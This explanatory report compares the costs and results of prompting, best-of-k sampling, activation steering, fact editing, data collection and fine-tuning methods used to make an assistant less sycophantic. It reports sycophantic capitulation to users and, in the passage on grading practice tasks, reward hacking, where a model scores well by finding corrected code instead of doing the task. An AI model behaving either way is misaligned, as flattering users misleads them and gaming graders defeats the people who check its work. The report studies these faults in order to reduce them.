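The cost of best-of-k grows with k, the number of answers generated per question. Sixteen answers of 300 tokens require 4,500 more output tokens than one answer. At 40 percent utilisation, the extra tokens would cost about $1,300 per million questions, and a reward model as large as the assistant would at least double that. The real cost would be higher, because a model reads prompt tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. *MO-CAPO* (2026) gives this as the reason output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Counting only arithmetic operations, fine-tuning on 10 million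 tokens would become cheaper than best-of-16 after fewer than 7,000 questions.

### Steering the model's internal activity

As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list, the *steering vector*, to these numbers while the model runs. To find a vector for sycophancy, a developer can run the model on pairs of sycophantic and honest answers to the same questions and subtract the averages:

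v = mean activations on sycophantic answers − mean activations on honest answers

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send requests through an interface can't use it.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, built such a vector from about 2,000 answer pairs. They compared it with ready-made vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, that were not designed for sycophancy. Without steering, Google's Gemma 2 27B chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7 percent of the time. The purpose-built vector lowered this by 8.9 percentage points and the Skeptic vector by 9.6. Anthropic's *persona vectors* (2025) automate the building of trait-specific vectors by generating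 contrasting responses from a written description of the trait.

Kelkar and colleagues' results for Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model, are harder to interpret because random vectors of the same strength also made it less sycophantic on average. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. On 16 factual claims, Qwen still gave the correct fact every time under the Skeptic and Judge vectors. Applying another role vector too strongly made it repeat one phrase endlessly. They did not test general ability.

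The company's assistant must become less sycophantic but still agree when the user is right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether steering could achieve this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by having users assert both sides of each topic. On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, steering cut agreement by 89 percent. But it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 to 20 percent, depending on how the items are grouped. The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but this simple steering vector reduced both.

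Many studies with favourable results leave out that check. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports reduced sycophancy in all 30 test configurations on models with 8 billion parameters, in the best case from 96 to 25 percent. Each steering vector needed at most 50 examples. But every test question included a false claim from an expert, so a model that simply rejected whatever the expert said would also have scored well.

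In the experiment closest to the company's problem, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a vector that would stop models from giving in when a user pushes back, and found none that worked. It also argues that tests of steering need a control for overfitting. A layer's activations contain thousands of numbers, so with only a few dozen examples, some direction will nearly always separate the cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm, just by chance. Where steering does help, it may miss the politer forms of the fault. In *Beacon* (2025), steering removed much of the openly emotional agreement, but the agreement that remained was increasingly hedged and avoided conflict.

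A gentler version of the method intervenes only when the model strays. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction that separates a model's usual assistant behaviour from other characters it can play, and then sets a minimum, τ, for activity along that direction:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along v. The formula raises this value to the minimum, τ, when it is lower and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. On Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, this method cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose their settings partly by their scores on those same four tests, so a new test might show some loss.

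Setting the minimum took 912,000 sample responses per model. If they averaged 300 tokens, generating them with the company's assistant would take at least 27 GPU-hours, or $80. A vector from 2,000 pairs of short answers would cost less than a dollar. Applying either one adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but the calibration may not hold everywhere. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimum values set in English did not transfer to other languages.

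### Rewriting single facts

When a model has one fact wrong, a developer can calculate a change to the weights that store it. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which dates from 2022. It treats a table of weights W in one of the model's layers as a store that turns a *key*, the activations for a subject such as a person's name, into a *value*, which leads the model to recall something about that subject. The developer finds the subject's key k and a value v that produces the new fact, then calculates

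W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the model should retrieve and the one it retrieves now. C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and using it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. After the edit, the key k retrieves exactly v. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) explains that ROME's successor, MEMIT, writes many facts in one batch. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

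The edited model costs no more to run than the original, but an edit can damage its other abilities, sometimes suddenly. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes "disabling edits", single changes that make a model collapse at once. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced such collapses partly to ROME's official software, which calculated keys in two inconsistent ways, and partly to the unusual activations of the first token in a text. Calculating the keys consistently prevented the collapses.

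Gradual damage has been harder to prevent. According to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), each edit also adds unintended noise, which over a long series moves the weights away from their original structure and erodes general abilities. In the experiments of *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), AlphaEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, preserved a model's general abilities through more edits than the other existing methods did, but those abilities still collapsed eventually. Editing therefore suits a few urgent corrections better than a steady stream of them, and removing a whole body of knowledge usually takes further training.

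Editing individual facts is the wrong way to fix the company's assistant, which already has the correct fact that 15 percent of 80 is 12. The problem is how it responds after the user objects, and no single fact controls that.

### Pricing the assistant, and when to train

The table shows the cost of each option for the 70-billion-parameter assistant, assuming $2.95 per GPU-hour, 40 percent utilisation and 300-token answers. It excludes staff time.

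| Method | Computing cost once | Added cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token instruction, no caching | Almost nothing | $290 |
| The same instruction, cached | Almost nothing | About $3, plus memory |
| Best of 16 answers | Almost nothing, if a sound scorer exists | At least $2,600, including scoring |
| Steering | Under $1 to about $80 | Almost nothing |
| Fact editing | Not suitable | Not suitable |
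| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, for comparison | $9 | Nothing |

It is sensible to try the instruction first because it is quick to write and easy to remove. To judge it, the company needs perhaps 500 test conversations that it did not use while writing the instruction. The user should be wrong in 250 of them and right in the other 250, and the users should range from calm to insistent or upset. With 250 conversations of each kind, a measured failure rate of 10 percent would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

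If the instruction passes both halves of the test, the company can keep it until the volume of answers makes fine-tuning cheaper. If the assistant stops accepting false corrections but also starts rejecting true ones, the instruction has only made it disagree more. The company should then reword the instruction and draw 16 answers to each conversation that still fails. If good answers appear often but the scorer doesn't pick them, the scorer is probably at fault. If good answers remain rare under every wording the company tries, it needs to train the model, because the instruction has not brought out the behaviour and selection has almost no good answers to choose from.

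## Collecting the examples, ratings and practice tasks

The data for training the assistant can take three forms. *Example answers*, used in supervised fine-tuning, show the model what to write. *Comparisons* record which of two answers a rater preferred. *Tasks with automatic scoring* let the model practise during reinforcement learning. Each form requires a different skill. People who write examples have to be able to produce the right answer, while raters only have to recognise the better of two. People who build scored tasks have to write checks that work on answers nobody has seen yet.

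### Example answers

OpenAI documented its methods unusually well for InstructGPT, its early assistant model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors wrote examples and rated the model's responses. OpenAI picked them with a screening test of how well they recognised harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. It then trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

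The contractors wrote about 13,000 example answers. They also wrote some of the prompts, because customers had rarely sent the earlier models anything like an instruction. Other prompts came from users of a trial interface, after OpenAI had told them it might train on their text. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user and removed personal details. It also split the training and test data by user, so the test measured performance on new users.

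Meta had millions of ready-made examples when it built Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, but set them aside. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that many lacked variety and quality, and that a smaller set from Meta's own suppliers gave notably better results. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples, still far more than the 1,000 in LIMA, the LLaMA experiment described earlier. Data from different suppliers led to markedly different models, so a buyer can't rely on the supplier's own checks. Meta also compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often just as good. It then shifted effort from writing examples to comparing answers.

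### Comparisons between answers

OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons, and 33,000 prompts gave at least 198,000. Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so they provide less information than the same number of independent judgements. Contractors agreed with one another on the better answer about 73 percent of the time.

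Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. A rater wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected new batches every week during training because a reward model can quickly become unreliable once the assistant starts to answer differently. For Llama 3, raters could also edit the answer they had chosen. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ranked the edited version above both originals, so one rater's work supplied both a comparison and an improved example.

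*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a human comparison. At $0.67 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $950,000. The real cost was probably higher, because the conversations averaged almost four turns.

### Tasks with automatic scoring

A practice task consists of a prompt and a grader, which is usually a program or a model with a marking scheme. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code.

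*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how one public project built coding tasks from 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. After filtering out unsuitable ones, the project ran the software's tests before and after each change. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing that had worked stopped working. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Another project creates more tasks from the same software by having a model insert bugs and keeping each bug that makes a test fail. In fields other than programming, specialists such as doctors and lawyers design the tasks and write the expected solutions or marking schemes.

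Checking a grader takes many rounds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in 2026, and the concern they heard most consistently was *reward hacking*, where a model scores well without doing the task, for example by finding the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Difficulty also matters, because a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. A task the model never completes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

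The interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a price of $20,000 was possible but rare. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. By July 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the best coding tasks cost more than $10,000 each (许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*).

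### What makes data more expensive

A person takes as long to write an example for a model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 700 billion. The data therefore costs the same for both, although fine-tuning the larger model takes a hundred times as much computing.

Useful ratings tend to cost more as the model improves. As Llama 2's chat model got better, raters marked a growing share of answer pairs as only negligibly different, and a reward model learns little from such pairs. On Meta's helpfulness data, its reward model predicted the rater's choice 81 percent of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when the difference was negligible.

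A developer in this position can buy more comparisons or hire raters with more expertise. Pay for expert raters varies widely between platforms. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised pay for AI-training work in law, medicine and finance at $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another.

High computing costs can also justify spending more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, consider a model that makes 64 attempts at a task and produces 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. They argue that a $100 task would waste much of that money. Their company sells such tasks. The $15 is a retail price, so the $2,400 is what the developer could earn by selling the computing to customers. The SemiAnalysis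 analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on comparable sales at 85 percent or more, and at that margin the computing would cost $360 or less to supply.

### Data spending compared with computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the total computing cost of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, counting only each model's final training run.

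The two totals don't cover the same work. Revenue includes everything the labelling companies sold that year, even data for experiments and for models that were never released. The computing total leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and the purchase of chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three developers. If the same range applied here, labelling would have cost 0.3 to 0.7 times as much as all research computing.

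Other errors make the estimate too low. Zhu and Kang quote a report that puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Revenue figures also leave out labelling by a developer's own staff.

Zhu and Kang also cite MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 samples. They assume that each human-labelled sample would cost $100, which would make the data 28 times as expensive as the computing. At $1 per sample, the price of a simple human-written example, the data would cost $140,000, less than the computing.

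Spending on data has since grown quickly. SemiAnalysis analysts expected leading developers to budget a combined total of well over $10 billion for reinforcement learning data in 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms. But Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so computing probably still costs the largest developers more than data does.

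### Using a model to write or rate the data

A developer can avoid most labelling costs by having a model do the work. Alpaca, an early fine-tuned version of LLaMA, learned from examples that an OpenAI model had written. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a method in which the developer writes a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. In a later stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and an AI rater picks the one that fits the principles better.

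Anthropic used no human labels for harmfulness in this process. One aim was to shorten the wait each time the objective changes, since the developer can edit the principles without collecting new human ratings.

AI ratings work better for some qualities than for others. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews experiments in which people compared models trained on AI ratings with models trained on human ratings. People had no significant preference between them for summarising or helpful conversation, but found the AI-rated models more harmless. In other work, AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct. The review describes human ratings as noisy with little bias, and AI ratings as consistent but more biased.

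*TaP* (2025) reports a test on 300 prompts in which human raters agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time and with AI raters about 80 to 90 percent of the time. The AI raters agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because models with the same bias will make the same mistakes.

In a newer test, Haupt and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to rank the work activities that 28 benchmark questions call for. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two human raters scored 0.72 with each other, and Claude scored 0.74 with one of them and 0.66 with the other. Claude was about as good as a second human rater, but the sample is small and ranking activities is very different from judging answers.

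If the company asks an AI rater which answer is better, the rater might favour the sycophantic one, like the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested. It would be safer to give the rater the correct answer and ask whether the assistant kept to it politely. In arithmetic, an ordinary program can check the number.

### Dividing the budget between examples and reinforcement learning

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to find the best use of a fixed labelling budget. With fewer than 1,000 items, example answers alone worked best. With more items, it usually helped to spend a growing share of the budget on comparisons between answers. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 items with a quarter of the budget spent on examples did as well as 20,000 items with three quarters spent on examples. Using comparisons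 alone worked badly, especially in mathematics, because the base models had not learned to set out their reasoning in steps. Spending less than 10 percent of the budget on examples largely fixed this problem.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how much the exact division matters. Let r be the share of the budget spent on examples and P(r) the resulting score. For a tolerance ε, the acceptable divisions are all those for which

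P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × the best score at any r

The experiments covered five values of r, from 0 to 100 percent, with budgets of up to 15,000 items. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 55 to 75 percent of the possible range of r was usually acceptable with a 10 percent tolerance in score. The acceptable range generally widened for larger models, partly because 10 percent of a high score is more points than 10 percent of a low one.

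They advise testing the five divisions on the smallest model in the same family, keeping those within 5 to 10 percent of the best, and using the midpoint of those for the large model. In their own data, this gave an acceptable division in 94 percent of cases at a tolerance of 5 percent, and in 97 percent at 10 percent.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) gives similar results for predicting what proteins do. With 20,000 items in total, using 20 percent as examples and the rest for reinforcement learning gave the best score, 0.947. Every mixture tested, up to an even split, came within about 3 percent of it, while reinforcement learning alone scored only 0.771.

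Applying this to the company's assistant takes some guesswork. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and they trained and tested each model on the same kind of task. The assistant has also already been through post-training, so it may need fewer examples to get started than a base model would.

### Pricing the dataset for the assistant

The fine-tuning run priced earlier used 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. The prices below for model-written data are based on the $2.40 per million tokens in Haupt and colleagues' cost estimate and on what Raghavendra and colleagues paid per item to use GPT-4o.

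| Data | Made by people | Made by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 example conversations | $10,000 to $20,000 | $24 to $46 |
| 20,000 comparisons | $13,400 | $22, plus the cost of generating the answers |

The prices for human work are probably too low for this job, because they come from simpler tasks. A convincing exchange in which a user objects and the assistant replies correctly might take ten minutes to write. At $24 an hour, that is $4 per conversation and $80,000 for the set, compared with $9 for the training run.

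The company could have a model write the conversations from questions with known answers, with the user wrong in half of them and right in the rest. A program would discard any in which the assistant ends on the wrong answer. People would then read 1,000 of the remaining conversations, at two minutes each, to look for rudeness, evasion or implausible users, which would cost $800 at $24 an hour. They should also write the 500 test conversations themselves, for about $2,000, because a test written by the same model would miss the same problems as the training data. The whole set would cost just under $3,000.

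## Supervised fine-tuning of all or some of the weights

One pass of full fine-tuning over the company's 20,000 conversations takes about 3 GPU-hours, or $9. At that price, computing cost is a poor reason to prefer one training method over another. The number of chips the company must rent at once and the quality of the result matter more. Both depend on a few settings and on which weights the training adjusts.

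### The training procedure

The first step is to format the examples. The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. The company should use exactly the same markers as in the assistant's earlier post-training, because those markers will also appear in its input when people use it.

If the training data does not clearly mark where a question ends and its answer begins, the model may continue the question before answering it. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes training BLOOMZ with only a space between each instruction and its answer. If a user asks BLOOMZ to translate a French sentence and leaves off the full stop, the model may add more French before translating.

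The software then computes the penalty on the answer alone. If x is everything before the answer and y₁ to yₙ are the answer's tokens, the penalty for one example is

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model takes the user's words as input but is not trained to produce them. Sutawika and colleagues divided the loss on each answer by n, the number of tokens in it, which gives a one-word answer the same weight as a long one. Many developers instead average over all the answer tokens in a batch, so longer answers count for more.

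Tokens without a penalty still cost money, because the model has to process the question before it can predict the answer, and the backward pass runs through the question too. The D in the 6ND rule therefore includes both question and answer tokens. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge trained models on four datasets from customers of Baseten, their employer. In the customer-support set, an average example for one model family had 5,513 input tokens and 167 answer tokens, so 97 percent of the tokens carried no penalty.

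In half of the conversations in the company's own data, the user is right to object because the assistant's first answer is wrong. The penalty should cover only the assistant's final reply, because applying it to every assistant turn would make those wrong first answers more likely.

The next choice is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment. The Adam algorithm divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Training barely changes the model if the rate is too low and can wreck it if the rate is too high.

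O'Neill and colleagues varied the learning rate across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For LoRA adapters, it was about 10⁻³, roughly 33 times higher, and hardly changed with model size. Gradually lowering the rate during the run worked better than keeping it constant at 10⁻³. At 3 × 10⁻³, several of the larger models became unstable, and some ended up worse than before training.

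These values may not hold at every model size. DeepMind fine-tuned the 280-billion-parameter Gopher at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the best full fine-tuning rate in the Baseten experiments. Rae and colleagues found that cutting the rate to a fifth slightly improved their largest models' predictions of Wikipedia text but tripled the computing. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it makes sense to try two or three rates.

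The last decision is when to stop training. One pass through the training examples is an *epoch*. After several epochs, a model may start to memorise the examples and get worse at predicting new ones, which is called *overfitting*. Developers watch for it by setting some examples aside and measuring the penalty on them during training, called the *validation loss*.

O'Neill and colleagues found that when they trained on 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its lowest point within about two epochs and then rose. However, automated graders rated the answers after eight epochs as no worse than the earlier ones, and sometimes better. Validation loss is useful for choosing among learning rates on the same model and data, but it is a poor guide to how many epochs to run.

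They still recommend about two epochs, because longer training often damaged the models' ability to follow other instructions. New examples also helped more than repeated ones. One pass over 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than two passes over 5,000, and the average reduction across such matched comparisons was 16 percent.

### GopherCite: 60 steps on 280 billion parameters

A very large model can learn a new format from very little training. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) turned Gopher into GopherCite, which answers questions from web search results and supports each answer with an exact quotation.

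No suitable dataset existed, so the researchers put a few examples in Gopher's prompt and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers. Contractors marked which answers were plausible and supported by their quotations, and only those went into the training data.

Training lasted 60 steps of 128 examples each and used 5,151 different question-and-answer pairs. Menick and colleagues ended it as soon as the model's predictions stopped improving on either of two validation sets, because they wanted to keep the model close to the original and preserve its general abilities.

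Each example could fill 4,096 tokens, most of them taken up by search results. The whole run therefore processed at most

60 × 128 × 4,096 = 31.5 million tokens

This is about 1/9,500 of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain Gopher, and under the 6ND rule it takes the same fraction of the pretraining compute. At the H100 price and utilisation assumed for the company, the run would take 37 GPU-hours and cost about $110.

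Memory was a tighter constraint than computing time. The run used 128 TPU v3 cores, which have 2 tebibytes of memory in total. To fit Gopher into it, Menick and colleagues used the Adafactor algorithm and low-precision numbers, recomputed activations, and left the table that converts tokens into activations unchanged.

After the 60 steps, the model quoted its sources verbatim about 75 percent of the time on new data. Human raters then judged several versions on 121 questions that required an explanation. The figures have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

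| Version | Answers both plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Gopher with a prompt, writing its own quotations | 20.7 percent |
| Fine-tuned Gopher, one answer | 36.4 percent |
| Fine-tuned Gopher, best of 64 answers | 57.9 percent |
| Further trained with reinforcement learning, best of 16 answers | 66.9 percent |

Fine-tuning helped, but choosing among the fine-tuned model's answers helped more. Another prompted version of Gopher, which used a text-matching program to find the quotations, scored 42.1 percent without fine-tuning. Much of the benefit of the 60 steps was therefore reliable quoting, which a developer could partly replace with ordinary software.

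### BLOOMZ: 13 billion tokens and an early plateau

BLOOM's developers wanted a model that could follow instructions in dozens of languages for tasks it had not been trained on. They made BLOOMZ by fine-tuning all 176 billion of BLOOM's weights on tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. The fine-tuning used 13 billion tokens, about 400 times as many as GopherCite's.

Sutawika and colleagues kept three kinds of task out of the training data and tested the model on them. Before fine-tuning, BLOOM scored close to chance on all three. The fine-tuned model, BLOOMZ, reached the following averages across languages with English instructions.

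| Task | Chance | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 33 percent | 53 percent |
| Choosing the right ending, on two tests | 50 percent | 73 and 82 percent |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 percent | 60 percent |

A model fine-tuned only on English tasks also improved in other languages. A behaviour may therefore carry over to languages missing from the fine-tuning examples, as long as the model learned those languages in pretraining.

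BLOOM's developers found that performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion of the 13 billion fine-tuning tokens. At the company's H100 price, training on all 13 billion would cost about $28,000, while stopping at the plateau would cost between $2,200 and $13,000. The developers chose the final version by its score on a validation set, so the extra training added to the cost but did not have to make the model worse.

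Some abilities got worse during the same run. Scores on translation and summarisation rose at first and then fell. On a programming test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt dropped from 15.5 to 12.1 percent, and BLOOMZ's solutions were 70 percent shorter than BLOOM's. Sutawika and colleagues traced this to the training examples, most of which had single-sentence answers, so the model learned to be brief.

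The researchers fixed part of the problem without training, by preventing the model from ending its answer too soon. This raised its score on one translation task by 9 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. The company's data could have a similar side effect. If every reply in which the assistant keeps to its position is two sentences long, the assistant may start giving two-sentence replies to everything.

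The researchers also gave the same training to mT5, a much smaller Google model with 13 billion parameters, and it did better than BLOOMZ on tasks left out of that training. They attribute this to mT5's different design and its longer pretraining, on a trillion tokens. Before paying to fine-tune a very large model, a developer could check whether a better-trained small one would do.

### Alpaca and LIMA

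In 2023, researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 model-written examples. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips, which costs $36 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The researchers spent less than $500 on the data.

For LIMA, the 1,000-example experiment, Meta fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 750,000 tokens, going through them 15 times. Training on the resulting total of 11 million tokens would take roughly 3 GPU-hours on H100s. The company's planned run, with 20 times as many examples and a single pass, would take about as many GPU-hours.

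LIMA's validation loss also rose during training, meaning that the model predicted held-out text less well, even as its answers improved. Its developers therefore chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by looking at answers to 50 held-out prompts.

LIMA was trained for fifteen epochs, far more than the two that O'Neill and colleagues recommend, but it began as a base model and had no earlier instruction training to lose. The company wants its assistant to keep almost all of what it learned in post-training, so two epochs is the safer limit.

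### Why training fewer weights saves little computing

Rae and colleagues fine-tuned the Gopher models in three ways. They trained all the weights, only the last 40 percent of the layers, or only the *biases*, which are small sets of numbers that a layer adds to its results. Training only the biases adjusts a tiny share of the model but still takes 66 percent as much computation as training everything.

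The backward pass has two halves, which take 2N FLOP per token each. One half calculates the adjustments to the weights, and training software can skip this for any weights that stay fixed. The other half passes the error signal down through the layers, and it has to continue until it reaches the lowest layer being trained.

| Weights trained | Forward pass | Passing the error down | Adjusting weights | Total | Share of full cost |
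|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2N | 2N | 2N | 6N | 100 percent |
| Biases in every layer | 2N | 2N | Almost 0 | 4N | 67 percent |
| Last 40 percent of layers | 2N | 0.8N | 0.8N | 3.6N | 60 percent |

Fine-tuning only some of the weights still requires a forward pass through the whole model, so it takes at least 2N floating-point operations per token, a third of the compute needed to fine-tune all of them.

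With the usual form of Adam, each trained weight takes 16 bytes of memory and each fixed weight takes 2. For the company's assistant, full fine-tuning needs 1,120 gigabytes, not counting the memory for activations. Training only the last 40 percent of the layers needs 532 gigabytes, and training only the biases needs little more than 140.

The three datasets were Wikipedia articles, summaries of financial news and Python code. Training all the weights consistently gave the best results. Training only the biases worked fairly well on Wikipedia and the summaries, and on the summaries it beat training the last 40 percent of layers. It made almost no difference on Python code, which had made up only a small part of Gopher's pretraining data.

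Training only the last 40 percent of the layers was never the most compute-efficient way to reach a given level of performance, because the compute saved on each token did not make up for slower progress. Limited memory can still justify it. Menick and colleagues kept the first 60 percent of the layers fixed for this reason when they went on to train GopherCite with reinforcement learning.

In the same experiments, a small model fine-tuned on a narrow task did better than a much larger model without fine-tuning. Rae and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. On the financial summaries, Gopher scored 7.69 without fine-tuning. The 7.1-billion-parameter version, a 39th of its size, scored 8.81 before fine-tuning and 6.74 after.

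### LoRA

LoRA gives every layer something to train while keeping the number of trained weights small. It leaves a table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables, A and B:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The *rank*, r, is a small number such as 16 or 64, and α controls the strength of the change. B starts filled with zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

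The adapter for one table has r × (d + k) weights, compared with d × k in the original. In a model with Chinchilla's dimensions, a typical attention table has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 has 524,288, which is 0.8 percent as many. Each of the 80 layers has four such tables and two larger ones that are four times as long on one side. Adapters for all of them come to

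80 × [4 × 32 × (8,192 + 8,192) + 2 × 32 × (8,192 + 32,768)] ≈ 377 million weights

The adapter has about half a percent as many weights as the assistant's 70 billion. The adapter and its training records take 6 gigabytes, and the fixed weights take 140. Two 80-gigabyte chips could just hold all of this, and four would leave comfortable room for activations. Full fine-tuning would need 16 chips.

The saving in computing is much smaller. LoRA needs about 4N FLOP per token, for the same reason as training only the biases, so the company's run would cost $6 instead of $9. The company may not save even that much, because O'Neill and colleagues found that a training step took almost as long with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, although their chips ran well below full speed.

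After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed. If the developer keeps the adapter separate instead, removing it would restore the old assistant exactly. One copy of the main weights can also be used with several adapters, for example one for each customer. At 2 bytes per weight, the company's adapter would be a file of less than 1 gigabyte.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less, because each expert needs its own adapter. In one model with 80 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, O'Neill and colleagues' rank-64 adapters had 8.9 billion weights. At 16 bytes each, these would need 142 gigabytes of memory, nearly as much as the model's own weights. The adapters and the model's weights together would still need less than a quarter of the memory that full fine-tuning requires.

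### Fitting a large model on one or two chips

With LoRA, the fixed weights take up most of the memory. QLoRA, introduced in 2023, shrinks them by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so QLoRA divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 preset levels. The levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

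The chip cannot calculate efficiently with these compressed weights, so the software converts each table back to 16 bits before using it and discards the converted copy afterwards. The adapter stays at higher precision throughout, which lets training compensate for some of the rounding errors.

Stored this way, the 65 billion weights of the largest LLaMA take up about 33 gigabytes. QLoRA fine-tuned that model on a single 48-gigabyte chip in 24 hours. The resulting model, Guanaco, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions graded by GPT-4. A test that small, graded by a model, is weak evidence that the two were equally good, but it did show that the training worked.

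The company's assistant would take up about 36 gigabytes in 4-bit form, plus 6 for a rank-32 adapter, which fits easily on one H100. The run would take two hours at 40 percent utilisation, and probably longer because of the conversions. Full fine-tuning would take 11 minutes on 16 chips.

A newer method trains every weight on a small number of chips. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkFT*, divide the weights into K chunks and train one chunk at a time. The gradients and running averages for that chunk sit in the chip's memory, and the records for the others wait in the computer's ordinary memory. For a model with M billion parameters, the chips need about

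2M + 16M ÷ K gigabytes

plus activations. Liu and colleagues used this method to fine-tune Llama 3 70B on two 80-gigabyte chips. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it took about a fifth longer than LoRA.

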